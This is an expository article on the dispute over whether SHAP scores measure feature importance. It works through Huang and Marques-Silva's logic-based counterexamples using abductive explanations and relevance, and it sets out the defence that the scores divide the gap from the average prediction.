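# Logic-Based Counterexamples to SHAP Scores as a Measure of Feature Importance

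## SHAP scores, abductive explanations and relevant features

SHAP scores divide a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the features of its input, such as an applicant's income or a patient's age. They are based on the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint undertaking among its participants. Researchers had applied the rule to model predictions for some years before Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the scores SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", and released software that estimates them.

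A rival approach explains a prediction without scores, by naming a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the remaining features take. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call the scoring approach explanation by feature attribution and the set-naming approach explanation by feature selection. Either can be used to identify which features mattered, but since 2023 the computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued that the two approaches give answers that conflict so badly that SHAP scores mislead the people who rely on them. Their argument depends on the exact definitions.

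### A prediction as a cooperative game

A classifier takes m features, numbered 1 to m, and assigns a class κ(x) to every possible combination x of their values. An *instance* is a particular input v together with its prediction c = κ(v). SHAP scores and abductive explanations both concern a single instance. They address why a particular applicant got a particular answer, for example, rather than which features matter to the model overall.

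Game theory enters through the *characteristic function*, the rule that gives every set of players in a cooperative game its payoff. In the SHAP game the players are the features. To find the payoff of a set S, hold the features in S at the values they have in v, let every other feature run through all its possible values, and average the model's output over the inputs that result:

φ(S) = the average of κ(x) over all inputs x that agree with v on S

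The payoff of the empty set is the model's average output over all inputs, and the payoff of the full set is c. Averaging requires numeric classes and a probability for each input. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a uniform distribution, which keeps the sums easy to check by hand.

Now imagine that the features arrive one at a time in a random order, every order being equally likely. Each arrival may move the payoff up or down, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change that its arrival makes. As a formula:

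Sv(i) = Σ w(S) · [φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S)], with w(S) = |S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m!

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight w(S) is the fraction of the m! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. *Verified SHAP* (2026) writes this weight more conveniently as 1/m divided by the number of sets of size |S| that leave out i. Each size therefore has a total weight of 1/m, split evenly among the sets of that size. With two features, the empty set and the set containing only the other feature each have weight 1/2. With three, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

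The *SHAP score* of a feature is its exact Shapley value in this game. The score is positive if fixing the feature raises the average output, on balance over all the orders, and negative if fixing it lowers the average. Huang and Marques-Silva read a score of 0 as "no contribution". In support, they cite a 2010 article by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, early users of the Shapley value for explaining predictions, who wrote that a feature without influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

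Why Shapley's rule and not some other way of dividing the payoff? Because only one rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores of all features add up to c − φ(∅), the gap between the prediction and the average output.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set scores 0.
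- Additivity: if the payoffs of one game are the sums of the payoffs of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Lundberg and Lee proved a version of this uniqueness result using three properties. "Local accuracy" is another name for efficiency, "missingness" means that absent features get a score of zero, and "consistency" means that a feature's score cannot fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set. All of these theorems take the characteristic function as given, and Létoffé and colleagues stress that each choice of this function leads to a different set of Shapley values.

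### Exact scores and the SHAP tool

The number of sets in the formula doubles with each additional feature, and each set requires an average over many inputs. Lundberg and Lee called exact computation "challenging" and offered approximations, among them Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for different sets of features. Their paper led to a software package, the *SHAP tool*, which estimates SHAP scores. Researchers in science, engineering and business use it to identify which inputs drive a model's predictions, for instance in models that predict battery ageing, or breast cancer from gene expression. According to a 2025 paper that Létoffé and colleagues quote, Lundberg and Lee's article had more than 34,000 citations by May of that year.

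Lundberg and Lee defined the payoff of S as a conditional expectation, in which the other features vary as they usually do when the features in S have the given values. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most widely used open-source packages instead take the marginal expectation, in which the other features vary as they do in the whole population. The two expectations differ when features are correlated, so the software can depart from the definition even without sampling error. They coincide for the small classifiers whose scores Huang and Marques-Silva work out, because features are independent under a uniform distribution over all inputs.

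Huang and Marques-Silva compared the tool's estimates with exact scores on six public datasets with yes/no features. They trained decision trees, for which a fast exact algorithm exists, and drew uniform samples from the trees so that the tool worked from the same assumption as the exact computation. The estimates never matched the exact scores, as expected, so the order in which the two rank the features is a fairer comparison. The tool ordered every pair of features correctly in only 113 of 3,200 instances, or 3.5 per cent. In about 70 per cent of instances it misordered eight pairs or fewer, out of 15 to 45 pairs depending on the dataset. These poor results are a separate problem from the counterexamples, which concern the exact scores. A better approximation would only bring the tool closer to the scores that Huang and Marques-Silva object to.

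### Sets of features that guarantee a prediction

Logic-based explanation begins with the same step as the SHAP game: hold the features in S at their values in v and let the others vary. But where the SHAP game averages the outputs, the logical approach checks whether every one of them equals c. If so, S is a *sufficient set*, which much of the literature calls a weak abductive explanation:

S is sufficient if κ(x) = c for every input x that agrees with v on S

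A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, and the full set of features is always sufficient, so a sufficient set can contain many unnecessary features. An *abductive explanation*, or AXp, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, compute one by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one at a time, leaving a feature out whenever an automated reasoner confirms that the remaining ones still guarantee the prediction. This takes one query per feature. An instance may have several AXps, and which one the procedure finds depends on the order in which the features are tried. Finding the smallest AXp is much harder and can take exponentially many queries.

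A *contrastive explanation*, or CXp, is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values change while the others are held fixed. It explains why the model did not predict some other class.

An admissions example from Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, has enough in it to show how AXps and CXps fit together. Their classifier admits or rejects a university applicant on four yes/no features: work experience, a first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam and a good grade average. An applicant with all four gets in. From their table of the sixteen possible decisions one can read off three AXps for this applicant:

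- work experience and grades
- first-time application, exam and grades
- work experience, first-time application and exam

Each AXp gives a rule that the classifier always follows, such as "if the applicant has work experience and good grades, admit". The same table gives the CXps. The applicant is still admitted after losing any single feature, or after losing both the first-time application and the exam. Losing any other pair leads to rejection, so those five pairs are the CXps.

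Each of those five pairs shares at least one feature with each of the three AXps. An AXp guarantees the prediction as long as its features stay fixed, so changing the prediction requires changing at least one feature in every AXp. Conversely, if a set of features includes at least one from every AXp, the remaining features contain no AXp, so they are not sufficient for the prediction, and some values of the features in the set will produce a different class. The CXps are therefore exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every AXp, which are called minimal hitting sets. By the same reasoning, the AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for explanations of classifiers, and Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, trace it to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing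 faults in a system from a model of how it should behave.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

A feature is *relevant* to an instance if it occurs in at least one AXp, *irrelevant* if it occurs in none, and *necessary* if it occurs in every AXp. By duality, the AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa. Every feature in a minimal hitting set belongs to at least one of the sets it hits, so a feature occurs in some AXp exactly when it occurs in some CXp.

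A feature i is irrelevant exactly when adding it to a set never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. If i is irrelevant, any sufficient set contains an AXp without i, so the set is still sufficient when i is removed. Under the same model, a feature can be relevant for one instance and irrelevant for another. For the applicant with all four features, every feature is relevant. Another applicant has work experience and good grades, but has applied before and failed the exam. The classifier admits this person too, but the only AXp is work experience and grades. The application history and the exam are therefore irrelevant for this applicant, although the classifier uses both for other people.

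The vocabulary of abductive explanations and relevance predates its use on classifiers. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In the logical version that Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob analysed in 1995, an explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with a background theory and, together with it, entails the observation. A hypothesis is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation, meaning one with no superfluous hypotheses. For a classifier, the theory is the model written as logical constraints, each hypothesis is "feature i has the value it has in v", and the observation is the prediction. Any set of these hypotheses is consistent with the theory because v is itself a possible input. Létoffé and colleagues spell out this translation because the link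 between AXps and abduction has recently been disputed, and their derivation seems sound for Boolean classifiers.

Abductive explanations (AXps) come from Boolean logic. A prime implicant of a formula is a minimal set of variable settings that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. Shih and colleagues used prime implicants to explain the decisions of Bayesian network classifiers. For classifiers with yes/no features and two classes, these explanations are what Marques-Silva and his co-authors call AXps. Ignatiev and colleagues recast the idea as abduction, extended it to any model that can be encoded for an automated reasoner, and tested it on neural networks.

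### Both explanations for x1 AND x2

A simple example is a classifier with two features, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 only when both are 1. It outputs 1 for one of the four possible inputs, so its average output φ(∅) is 1/4.

| | Input (1, 1), prediction 1 | Input (0, 0), prediction 0 |
|---|---|---|
| φ(∅) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| φ({1}) and φ({2}) | 1/2 | 0 |
| φ({1, 2}) | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP score of each feature | 3/8 | −1/8 |
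| AXps | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |
| CXps | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |

At (1, 1), fixing a feature first raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2, and fixing it second raises the average from 1/2 to 1. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so each feature's score is ½ · ¼ + ½ · ½ = 3/8. The two scores sum to 3/4, the difference between the prediction and the average output, as efficiency requires. Neither feature guarantees the output 1 without the other, so the pair is the only AXp, and changing either feature flips the prediction.

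At (0, 0), each feature is *decisive*, meaning that its value alone is a sufficient set, and changing the prediction requires changing both features. Fixing either feature first lowers the average prediction from 1/4 to 0, and then fixing the other has no effect, so each SHAP score is ½ · (−¼) + ½ · 0 = −1/8. A decisive feature's score is thus only a third the size of the score that a merely necessary feature gets at (1, 1), because the efficiency axiom requires the scores at (0, 0) to sum to −1/4 and symmetry divides that sum equally.

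At both inputs, the two features are relevant and have non-zero scores, so the scores agree with relevance. They disagree at the mixed input (1, 0), where {2} is the only AXp, so feature 1 is irrelevant but still has a score of 1/8.

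## The case that SHAP scores mislead

Huang and Marques-Silva found mismatches like the one at (1, 0) by accident. They had set out to compare the SHAP tool's results with exact scores, which became feasible in 2021, when other researchers published fast algorithms for computing exact scores. To check separately which features mattered, they listed all the AXps of a prediction. They then noticed that some features in no AXp had non-zero scores, and that some features in an AXp scored exactly zero. Their February 2023 paper therefore shifts its focus from the software to the scores themselves.

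### What an importance score should do

*Logic-Based Counterexamples to SHAP Scores as a Measure of Feature Importance* requires an importance score to be zero for an irrelevant feature and nonzero for a relevant one. These requirements don't determine how large a relevant feature's score should be, so many scoring rules could meet both.

The first demand is modest because it covers only features that never help to guarantee the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives three reasons for leaving such a feature out of an explanation. First, Occam's razor favours the simplest adequate explanation. Second, without a minimality requirement, the full set of features would explain every prediction, which would be useless. Third, once the features of an AXp are fixed, an irrelevant feature can take any value without changing the prediction. This is true of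 any feature outside that AXp, but only irrelevant features are outside every AXp.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that irrelevant features stay irrelevant even if "minimal" means "as few features as possible", a stricter condition than having no superfluous feature. The smallest sufficient sets are themselves AXps, so a feature that occurs in no AXp cannot occur in any of them.

The paper also uses adversarial examples, which are inputs close to a given one that get a different prediction. If someone changes the prediction without changing any feature unnecessarily, the changed features are all relevant, and every relevant feature occurs in some minimal change of this kind. This is weaker support than it looks, because these minimal changes are the CXps and the result follows from duality. It does give relevance a practical meaning, since an applicant who wants a different answer never needs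 to change an irrelevant feature.

The demands also match what advocates of the Shapley value had promised. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that the axioms together ensure that any effect the features have on the classifier's output will show up in the contributions. They did not formally define "effect" or "influence", and Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that their refutation assumes the ordinary meaning of both words.

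With relevance as the yardstick, they define four ways in which the scores of an instance can go wrong:

- I1: an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score.
- I2: an irrelevant feature has a larger score, in absolute value, than a relevant feature.
- I3: a relevant feature has a score of zero.
- I4: an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and, in the same instance, a relevant feature has a score of zero.

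I1 is the mildest issue. Huang and Marques-Silva allow that it might be tolerable if irrelevant features always ranked last, since the order of the features is what matters to a person making a decision. But in I2 an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one, and I4 is an extreme form of I2.

### A switch with three features

The first counterexample in the February 2023 paper is the function (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x3). When feature 1 (x1) is 1, the output equals x2, and when it is 0, the output equals x3. Four of the eight inputs give 1, so the average output is 1/2.

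At the input (1, 0, 1) the switch selects x2, and the output is 0. Fixing x1 and x2 guarantees this output, and no other minimal set does, so {1, 2} is the only AXp and feature 3 is irrelevant. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and the AXps are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The set {2, 3} is an AXp because the position of the switch makes no difference when x2 and x3 are both 1. All three features are therefore relevant. The average outputs are as follows.

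| Fixed features | Average output at (1, 0, 1) | Average output at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| all | 0 | 1 |

Each score is the weighted sum of four changes in the average, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. At (1, 0, 1) this gives:

- Feature 1: ⅓ · 0 + ⅙ · (−¼) + ⅙ · (−¼) + ⅓ · (−½) = −1/4
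- Feature 2: ⅓ · (−¼) + ⅙ · (−½) + ⅙ · (−¼) + ⅓ · (−½) = −3/8
- Feature 3: ⅓ · ¼ + ⅙ · 0 + ⅙ · ¼ + ⅓ · 0 = 1/8

And at (1, 1, 1):

- Feature 1: ⅓ · 0 + ⅙ · ¼ + ⅙ · (−¼) + ⅓ · 0 = 0
- Feature 2: ⅓ · ¼ + ⅙ · ½ + ⅙ · ¼ + ⅓ · ½ = 3/8
- Feature 3: ⅓ · ¼ + ⅙ · 0 + ⅙ · ¼ + ⅓ · 0 = 1/8

The score of 1/8 for feature 3 at (1, 0, 1) is a case of I1. A reader would conclude that x3 = 1 pushed against the output of 0, although x3 has no effect when the switch is at 1. A defender would answer that x3 = 1 does raise the average output while the switch's position is unknown. The zero for feature 1 at (1, 1, 1) is a case of I3. Fixing x1 after x2 raises the average from 3/4 to 1, and fixing it after x3 lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2, so the two changes cancel. Yet "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" is a complete reason for the output, and it is no longer complete without x1.

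Neither instance has an irrelevant feature that outranks a relevant one. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a yes/no classifier in which one does. It has four features and outputs 1 only for 0111, 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111. At (0, 0, 1, 1) the output is 0, the AXps are {1, 2} and {2, 4}, and the scores of features 1 to 4 are −1/8, −1/3, 1/12 and 0. This instance shows I4 because the irrelevant feature 3 scores 1/12, higher than the relevant feature 4, which scores 0. The paper presents the belief in Shapley values as the third of three myths about explainable AI. The other two are that simple models such as decision trees are interpretable on their own, and that tools which ignore a model's inner workings can find sets of features sufficient for its predictions.

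### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

The switch is simple enough to devise by hand. To look for worse cases, Huang and Marques-Silva used a computer to enumerate all 65,536 functions of four yes/no features. For each function and each of its sixteen inputs, they calculated the exact scores from the truth table and checked which features were relevant.

The results include instances where every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one. The paper's example has the outputs 0110101111111111, listed from input 0000 to input 1111. (The paper prints seventeen digits, one too many, but these sixteen reproduce its reported scores.) The output is 0 when x1 = 0 and the other three features are 000, 011 or 101, and 1 otherwise.

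At (0, 0, 0, 1) the output is 1. Changing x2, x3 or x4 alone gives the only three inputs with output 0, so all three features must stay fixed to guarantee the prediction. With them fixed, the output is 1 for either value of x1, so the only AXp is {2, 3, 4} and feature 1 is irrelevant.

Features 2, 3 and 4 play interchangeable roles in this instance, so four rows are enough to show all sixteen averages.

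| Fixed features among 2, 3 and 4 | Average output, x1 not fixed | Average output, x1 fixed | Change from fixing x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13/16 | 5/8 | −3/16 |
| any one | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| any two | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row has a total weight of 1/4, so the score of feature 1 is a quarter of the sum of the last column, which is −11/64 or about −0.172.

Feature 2 changes the average in only four of its eight steps. If it arrives first, the average falls from 13/16 to 3/4, and if it arrives right after feature 1, the average falls from 5/8 to 1/2. If it follows features 3 and 4, the average rises from 3/4 to 1, and if it comes last of all, the average rises from 1/2 to 1. Multiplying each change by its weight gives

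¼ · (−1/16) + 1/12 · (−1/8) + 1/12 · ¼ + ¼ · ½ = 23/192,

or about 0.120. Features 3 and 4 get the same score. The irrelevant feature thus has the largest score in absolute value, about 1.4 times that of each feature that guarantees the prediction.

The main example in Marques-Silva and Huang's July 2023 paper is a mirrored version of the same example. Their function outputs 1 when x1 = 0 and exactly one of the other features is 1, and they explain the output 0 at (0, 0, 0, 0). Swapping the two outputs and the two values of x4 turns one function into the other, which reverses the sign of every score but doesn't change its size.

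Marques-Silva and Huang also respond there to an objection about signs. Feature 1's score has the opposite sign from the other three, so one might read it as a measure of resistance to the prediction, which the relevant features overcame. They answer that feature 1 plays no part in either producing the output 0 or changing it, so there is no resistance to measure. They add three more issues: an irrelevant feature with the largest score (I5), an irrelevant and a relevant feature with scores of the same sign (I6), and an irrelevant feature that outranks a relevant one of the same sign (I7). All three occur among the functions of four features, and the objection about signs doesn't apply to I7.

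Irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in larger classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (September 2023) contains a proof that this can happen in yes/no functions with any number of features. For example, if the four-feature classifier is given ten relevant features instead of three, and its output is 0 only when x1 = 0 and exactly one of the ten differs from its value in the instance, then the set of all ten is the only AXp. Feature 1 is irrelevant but scores about −0.090, while each relevant feature scores about 0.0095, so feature 1's score is more than nine times larger in magnitude. The gap is this large because the relevant features' credit is split ten ways, while feature 1's is not split.

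### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Up to this point all the counterexamples had yes/no features and two classes, and Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated the complaint that such classifiers are a special case. Their second report of September 2023 therefore turns to classifiers with more classes. The simplest has two yes/no features and the classes 0, 3 and 4:

- if x1 = 1, the output is 3;
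- if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the output is 4;
- if x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, the output is 0.

At (1, 1) the output is 3. Feature 1 alone decides this, because the output is 3 whenever x1 = 1 and never when x1 = 0. The only AXp is therefore {1}, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

The average output over the four inputs is (3 + 3 + 4 + 0)/4 = 5/2. Fixing x1 = 1 gives an average of 3. Fixing x2 = 1 leaves the outputs 3 and 4, which average 7/2, and fixing both gives 3. The scores follow:

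- Feature 1: ½ · (3 − 5/2) + ½ · (3 − 7/2) = ¼ − ¼ = 0
- Feature 2: ½ · (7/2 − 5/2) + ½ · (3 − 3) = 1/2

In the starkest counterexample, the feature that determines the prediction gets a SHAP score of zero, and the feature that has no effect on it gets all the credit.

Huang and Marques-Silva show that the numbers 0, 3 and 4 are one choice among infinitely many. If the output is α when x1 = 1, β when only x2 is 1 and γ when both are 0, then at (1, 1) feature 1 scores α/2 − 3β/8 − γ/8 and feature 2 scores (β − γ)/8. Feature 1's score is 0 whenever α lies three quarters of the way from γ to β, while feature 2's score is proportional to the difference between β and γ. With γ = 0, α = 300 and β = 400, feature 1 still scores 0 and feature 2 scores 50.

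The formulas also show how much the scores depend on the numbering of the classes. If the classes are only names, a developer could swap the labels 0 and 4. The classifier would still sort inputs into the same groups and {1} would still be the only AXp, but feature 1 would now score 1 and feature 2 would score −1/2. When the outputs are real quantities, such as days in hospital, the numbers are not arbitrary, and the score of feature 2 reflects a real difference between averages.

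A misleading ranking doesn't require the careful choice of numbers that an exact zero does. In another classifier from the same report, feature 1 is yes/no and features 2 and 3 take the values 0, 1 and 2. The classifier outputs 1 when x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 2 if x2 and x3 are both 2, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 2, 2), feature 1 is again decisive and the other two are irrelevant, yet feature 1 scores 1/54 and each of the others scores ten times as much, 5/27. All three scores are positive, so the objection about signs fails here too.

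*Explainability is NOT a Game* carries a note that *Communications of the ACM* had accepted an extensively revised version. That version, published in 2024, makes decision trees with several numeric classes its main examples and reduces the functions of four yes/no features to secondary ones. The change makes the argument easier to check, because a reader can see from the tree that one feature decides the prediction.

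### Where the non-zero scores come from

All these examples share a mechanism, which Huang and Marques-Silva describe in their first paper. If a set of features is sufficient to fix the prediction at c, the average output is c and stays at c when another feature is added, so the term for that step in the Shapley formula is zero. Every non-zero term comes from adding a feature to a set that is not sufficient.

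Adding a feature to an open set either makes the set sufficient, which settles the prediction, or leaves it open, in which case the average may change but the prediction remains undecided. An irrelevant feature never settles a prediction, so its score comes entirely from additions that leave the prediction undecided. A relevant feature's score can come from both kinds of addition.

| Instance and feature | Relevant? | Part from steps that settle the prediction | Part from steps that leave it open | SHAP score |
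|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at (1, 0, 1), feature 3 | no | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Switch at (1, 1, 1), feature 1 | yes | 1/24 | −1/24 | 0 |
| Four features at (0, 0, 0, 1), feature 1 | no | 0 | −11/64 | −11/64 |
| Four features at (0, 0, 0, 1), feature 2 | yes | 7/48 | −5/192 | 23/192 |
| Classes 0, 3 and 4 at (1, 1), feature 1 | yes | ¼ − ¼ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classes 0, 3 and 4 at (1, 1), feature 2 | no | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

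The two zeros in the last column have different causes. In the switch, adding feature 1 to feature 2 settles the prediction and contributes 1/24 to feature 1's score, while adding it to feature 3 doesn't settle the prediction and contributes -1/24. In the classifier with three classes, adding feature 1 settles the prediction in both cases, but the contributions cancel because one raises the average to 3 and the other lowers it to 3. This second kind of cancellation cannot happen with the classes 0 and 1, because the prediction is then always the highest or lowest possible output, so every step that settles it moves the average in the same direction.

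Marques-Silva and Huang attribute the misleading scores to the sets of features that SHAP considers. They write that Shapley's original setting allows every coalition of players, but that in explanation some sets of features "should not be considered when assigning importance to a feature". They do not specify in that passage which sets to exclude. Excluding every open set would make all the scores zero, because the steps that settle a prediction also begin from open sets. Excluding only the steps that leave the prediction open would correct the scores for the switch and the four-feature function. It would also remove the undeserved 1/2 from feature 2 in the classifier with three classes, but feature 1 would still score zero there, because its two remaining terms depend on the numbers that stand for the classes.

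## The defence that SHAP scores answer a different question

Dropping the steps that leave a prediction open would give every irrelevant feature a score of zero, but a defender of SHAP scores sees no reason to do so. On this view, a SHAP score measures how far a feature's value moves the model's expected output away from its average. A value can move the expected output without helping to guarantee any particular output. AXps already answer the separate question of which features guarantee the prediction.

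### Shares of the gap from the average

Létoffé and colleagues describe the Shapley value as one way of dividing the worth of a game, which is the payoff of the full set of players. Game theorists usually give the empty set a payoff of 0, so the whole worth is divided. In the SHAP game, the empty set's payoff is the model's average output. Subtracting this average from the payoff of every set restores the convention and changes no score, because a score depends only on differences between payoffs. The features' scores therefore add up to the gap between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. This is the efficiency axiom, which Lundberg and Lee built into SHAP in 2017, so the defence predates the counterexamples.

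The first two counterexamples look less strange as divisions of a gap:

| Instance | Average output | Prediction | Gap | Scores of the features, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at (1, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 |
| Four features at (0, 0, 0, 1) | 13/16 | 1 | 3/16 | −11/64, 23/192, 23/192, 23/192 |

In the switch, the scores must add up to the fall of 1/2 from the average output to the actual output. Fixing x3 = 1 alone raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4, because the output is then always 1 when the switch selects x3. Once x1 = 1 is fixed, x3 makes no difference. The score of 1/8 for x3 averages over both situations, so features 1 and 2 together must account for a fall of 5/8.

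The four-feature model can output 0 only when x1 = 0, so learning only that x1 = 0 lowers the expected output from 13/16 to 5/8. Drops of this kind give feature 1 its score of −11/64. The other three scores total 23/64, so all four sum to 3/16, the gap between the output of 1 and the average. An epidemiologist might call x1 = 0 a risk factor for the output 0, and a risk factor remains one even in a patient who stays healthy. The defender can therefore accept Marques-Silva and Huang's point that feature 1 plays no part in this prediction, since their point concerns one input and the risk concerns all sixteen.

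A prediction can need explaining even when it equals the average prediction. Suppose that a model outputs 2 when x1 = 1, 4 when only x2 is 1, and 0 when both features are 0. At (1, 1) the prediction is 2, which is also the average over the four inputs, so the SHAP scores must sum to zero. They are −1/2 for feature 1 and 1/2 for feature 2. But x1 = 1 guarantees the prediction on its own, so it answers the question "why 2?". The scores instead answer "why this far from the average?", and here they are two contributions that offset each other because the difference is zero.

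### Why no axiom fails

The null-player axiom gives a score of 0 to a feature that adds nothing to any set, but it does not guarantee that irrelevant features score 0. In the SHAP game, a feature adds nothing if fixing it never changes the average output, whichever other features are already fixed. Irrelevance only requires that fixing the feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

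For yes/no features and a uniform distribution, it is possible to work out exactly which features the axiom covers. Let d(x) be the difference that feature i makes at an input x, that is, the output when feature i has its value in v minus the output when it has the other value. Then

φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S) = ½ · the average of d(x) over all inputs x that agree with v on S

A null player needs this average to be 0 for every set S. First let S contain all the other features. Only one combination of their values remains, so d must be 0 at v itself. Now free one of the other features. Two combinations remain, d is already 0 at one of them, and so it must be 0 at the other. Freeing two features leaves four combinations, three of which the earlier steps have settled, and so on until d is 0 everywhere. A null player in this game is a feature that the model ignores for every input. (With three or more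 values per feature, positive and negative differences can cancel, so a feature that the model uses might be a null player by coincidence.)

Irrelevance is a much weaker condition than being a null player. The exam is irrelevant for the university applicant who gets in on work experience and grades, but it matters for other applicants, so it is not a null player and the axiom does not constrain its score. The same goes for x3 in the switch and x1 in the four-feature function. All four axioms hold in every counterexample because the scores are Shapley values by construction.

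The converse of the axiom doesn't hold either, since a feature can score 0 without being a null player. In the switch at (1, 1, 1), x1 scores 0 only because two opposite changes cancel, so a reader who takes the zero to mean "no effect" is wrong even about the average output.

The critics now agree with the defence on the axioms. In July 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". By May 2024 they had narrowed their criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the fault solely to the characteristic functions that earlier researchers chose, not to the use of Shapley values as such. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Letoffe (2025) likewise object to the "current use" of Shapley values and accept that the key axioms hold for any characteristic function. So the dispute is about which game represents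 the question that a reader of the scores is asking.

### When the decisive feature gets no share

The defence has more trouble with a feature that settles the prediction alone and scores 0. Class numbering made the earlier case of the classes 0, 3 and 4 easy to dismiss, but Létoffé and colleagues also give a version with real quantities. Their regression model has two yes/no features. It outputs 1 when x1 = 1, 3/2 when only x2 is 1, and −1/2 when both are 0. The average output is 3/4, so at (1, 1), where the output is 1, the gap is 1/4. The features can arrive in two orders:

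| Order of arrival | Change when x1 = 1 is fixed | Change when x2 = 1 is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then feature 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Feature 2, then feature 1 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0 | 1/4 |

In the first order, feature 1 closes the whole gap. In the second, feature 2 overshoots, raising the average to 5/4, and feature 1 brings it back to 1. Every entry in the first two rows is defensible because it is a correct statement about an average. The last row is harder to defend as an explanation because it assigns the whole gap to feature 2, which cannot affect the output while x1 = 1, and gives feature 1 the same score as a feature the model never uses.

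This difficulty arises because the score averages the feature's opposite effects in different situations into a single number. It doesn't depend on relevance or any other idea from logic. The gap reading explains the 0, but someone who sees only the two scores cannot tell that feature 1 moved the average in both orders, or that it fixed the output.

### The objections that the critics record

Most of the explicit objections to the counterexamples are known only from the critics themselves, Huang and Marques-Silva, who list four in their second report of September 2023 and answer each. They say that some of these began as comments on their earlier reports, but they don't name the commenters. They thank Leopoldo Bertossi, a co-author of one of the fast algorithms for exact scores, and seven other colleagues for discussions that helped motivate the work, but this doesn't show whether any of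 the eight held any of the objections.

Critics of the counterexamples might reject the definition of relevance on which the mismatches depend. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that this definition comes from logic-based abduction. Abduction also allows definitions in which a user ranks the hypotheses or attaches penalties to them, but Huang and Marques-Silva set these aside because Shapley values do not depend on a user's preferences. Counting only the smallest explanations would not make any irrelevant feature relevant, and it would change nothing in most of their examples, which have a single AXp.

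One of their own instances, from a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, shows that the choice can matter, though it doesn't help the defence much. The patient's prediction has four AXps: {2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 5, 6, 7}. Feature 5, the kind of area where the patient lives, is relevant because it occurs in the last of these, but it scores 0. If only the smallest explanation, {2}, counts, feature 5 becomes irrelevant and its score of 0 is no longer a mismatch. But feature 1, the patient's age group, also becomes irrelevant, and its score of 0.117, against 0.137 for feature 2, is a larger mismatch than the one removed.

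This reply covers only rival definitions of an abductive explanation. It does not answer the objection that SHAP scores were never meant to track sufficient sets, because that objection applies whichever version of sufficiency the critics use.

The second objection about definitions is that several kinds of Shapley value are used to explain models, and the critics examined one. The main alternative replaces averaging with a *baseline*, a fixed reference input. The payoff of a set S is then the model's output on a single input, which takes the values of the features in S from the instance and all other values from the baseline. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that in their first experiments on yes/no classifiers, baselines produced far more mismatches than averaging did. They gave no figures and promised to document this in later work, so the reply is weak evidence by itself.

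A calculation with the switch at (1, 0, 1) makes it plausible, though. Take the baseline (0, 0, 0). Fixing x3 alone gives the input (0, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and so does fixing x2 and x3 together. All the other sets give 0. The scores are

- Feature 1: ⅓ · 0 + ⅙ · 0 + ⅙ · (−1) + ⅓ · (−1) = −1/2
- Feature 2: 0, because every change is 0
- Feature 3: ⅓ · 1 + ⅙ · 0 + ⅙ · 1 + ⅓ · 0 = 1/2

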